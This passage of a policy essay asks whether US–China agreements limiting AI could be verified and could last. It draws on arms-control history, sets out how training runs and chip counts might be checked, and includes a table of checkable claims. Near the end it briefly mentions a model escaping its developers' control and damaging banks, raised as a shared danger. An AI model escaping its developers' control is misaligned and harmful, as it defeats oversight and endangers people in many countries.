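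A technology can also move from one group to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites for that breakthrough, but Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the change in the rockets.

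Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the US space shuttle on a list of banned weapons, and the United States refused.

The 24 are all weapons or the vehicles that carry them. AI is not among them, but it scores badly on every test. A model that plans deliveries and one that plans air strikes can be nearly identical files, trained in the same building by the same methods. Converting one to the other may take days of further training, or only new instructions. Banks, hospitals and armies all use AI, and an extra copy of a model costs almost nothing. A general agreement to limit "military AI" would be deep in the dead zone, close to cyber weapons.

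In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser to Biden, describes the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons as fairly straightforward, whereas the same AI model can advance science and do lethal harm. Vaynman and Volpe, by contrast, think civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, and that states accepted inspectors because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. If they are right, AI's spread through the economy may be a bigger obstacle to agreements than its dual use.

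Their theory is better at explaining which agreements states reach than which ones last. Long-range missiles are in the most favourable group, yet Russia stopped New START's inspections. Biological weapons are in the least favourable group, but the ban on them has been in force since 1975.

### What another government could check today

An AI agreement could avoid the need to tell military training runs from civilian ones by limiting all very large runs. Inspectors would then need to know only how much computing took place. But both countries would also give up civilian benefits.

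Very large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose a forbidden model needs 100,000 advanced chips for three months, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The site would use 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that such a site needs. A site with 10,000 chips would be harder to spot, but the same work would take 30 months. Dividing the 100,000 chips among many small sites would also make them harder to find, but slow connections between the sites would delay the training.

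Counting chips is harder. Sales records and visits to data centres would cover most of them but miss smuggled chips and secret domestic production. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 97% of them, the other 30,000 could train the forbidden model in ten months, so even a 3% error could make the limit fail.

A developer could prove the size of a declared training run by saving copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and check that each led from one copy to the next. The reruns would have to happen on machines both governments trusted, to protect the company's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues found that such methods are still immature. Even a perfect rerun would confirm only the run the company had declared.

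| Claim | Could a rival check it today? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| "We have no secret giant data centre" | Largely, by satellite | Smaller sites, and rented computers abroad |
| "We have this many advanced chips" | Partly, with records and visits | Smuggled or secretly made chips |
| "This training run was the size we declared" | Only with methods still in development | Undeclared runs |
| "We deleted the model" | No | A copy on any drive |
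| "An officer approves every strike" | No | Decisions inside military networks |

The last row matters for the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen, because neither country could confirm that the other was keeping to it.

AI may still be easier to monitor than germs, at least while a model is being trained. A laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a single vial with equipment that any vaccine maker owns, whereas training a leading model takes a great deal of electricity and scarce chips that only a few factories can make. Biopreparat's size alone did not expose it, because satellites could not show what its buildings were for, but a limit on all large training runs would apply regardless of their purpose.

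The advantage shrinks once training is over. A finished model fits on a few drives and runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, so inspectors would find it at least as hard to trace as a microbial culture. Training methods that need less computing power would shrink the advantage further.

### Which differences make collapse more likely

**Private developers.** Kissinger and Allison (2023) point out in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments owned the missiles that the nuclear treaties limited. A company could break a limit before its government knew, and the other side would have to decide whether to believe that the government hadn't known. This makes accidental breaches and quarrels over them more likely. Private development may make a deliberate secret breach less likely in the United States, where engineers change jobs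 and talk to journalists. But Washington could not count on similar leaks from China, so private development probably makes an agreement more fragile overall.

A ban on possessing certain AI models would be more likely to collapse than a ban on missiles, because models are easy to copy and each side would suspect the other of keeping a copy. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy their missiles, and building new ones would have taken years. No inspector can watch the destruction of every copy of a model. Copying is a smaller problem for a limit on future training, and it hardly affects a promise to report accidents. It might even strengthen that promise, because an escaped model can spread quickly across borders.

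Kissinger and Allison argue that AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. It could also make a treaty outdated after it is signed. Suppose two governments cap the computing power used to train any one model, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a model trained at the cap could do what would have required eight times the cap at the start. Both governments could comply fully and still face the danger they meant to prevent. The ABM Treaty had a milder form of this problem in 1985, when lawyers argued over whether its definitions covered new technology. Regular revision would help, but it would also give each side repeated chances to demand better terms or leave.

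**AI has no agreed unit to limit.** New START's negotiators could argue about how to count a bomber, but they agreed on what a warhead was. Sullivan observes that it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything an algorithm can do. Governments could measure chips, electricity, calculations or scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and each measure would favour a different country. A country with fewer chips but more efficient methods would want to limit chips, while its rival would prefer to limit abilities. Such a dispute would make a limit harder to agree on and easier to abandon, but an incident channel would avoid this problem because it needs no measure of overall power.

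**Countries outside the agreement.** The United States and China lead in AI by a wide margin, so for now a limit between the two would cover most of the leading developers. Kissinger and Allison see this as a brief opportunity, comparable to the years when only two superpowers had large nuclear arsenals. In that respect, an early AI agreement would be in a better position than the INF Treaty was by the 2010s, when China, which was not a party, had built up a large missile force.

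The period in which two countries can limit a technology on their own could be much shorter for AI than it was for missiles. China needed decades to build its missile force, but a company in a third country can download an open model and improve it within weeks. If outsiders approached a US–China limit, Washington and Beijing would each have a reason to abandon it. Persuading another government to join the agreement would not remove the models that people had already downloaded.

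Sullivan notes that arms control mostly dealt with states threatening each other, while AI could also help terrorists or escape its developers' control. A government gains nothing when a terrorist uses its rival's model to make a weapon, or when an escaped model damages banks in both countries. These shared dangers are the main reason to expect some AI agreements to outlast the nuclear treaties, especially agreements on warnings and safeguards. They give much less reason to expect a cap on capabilities to last, because each government might still believe that staying ahead was safest.
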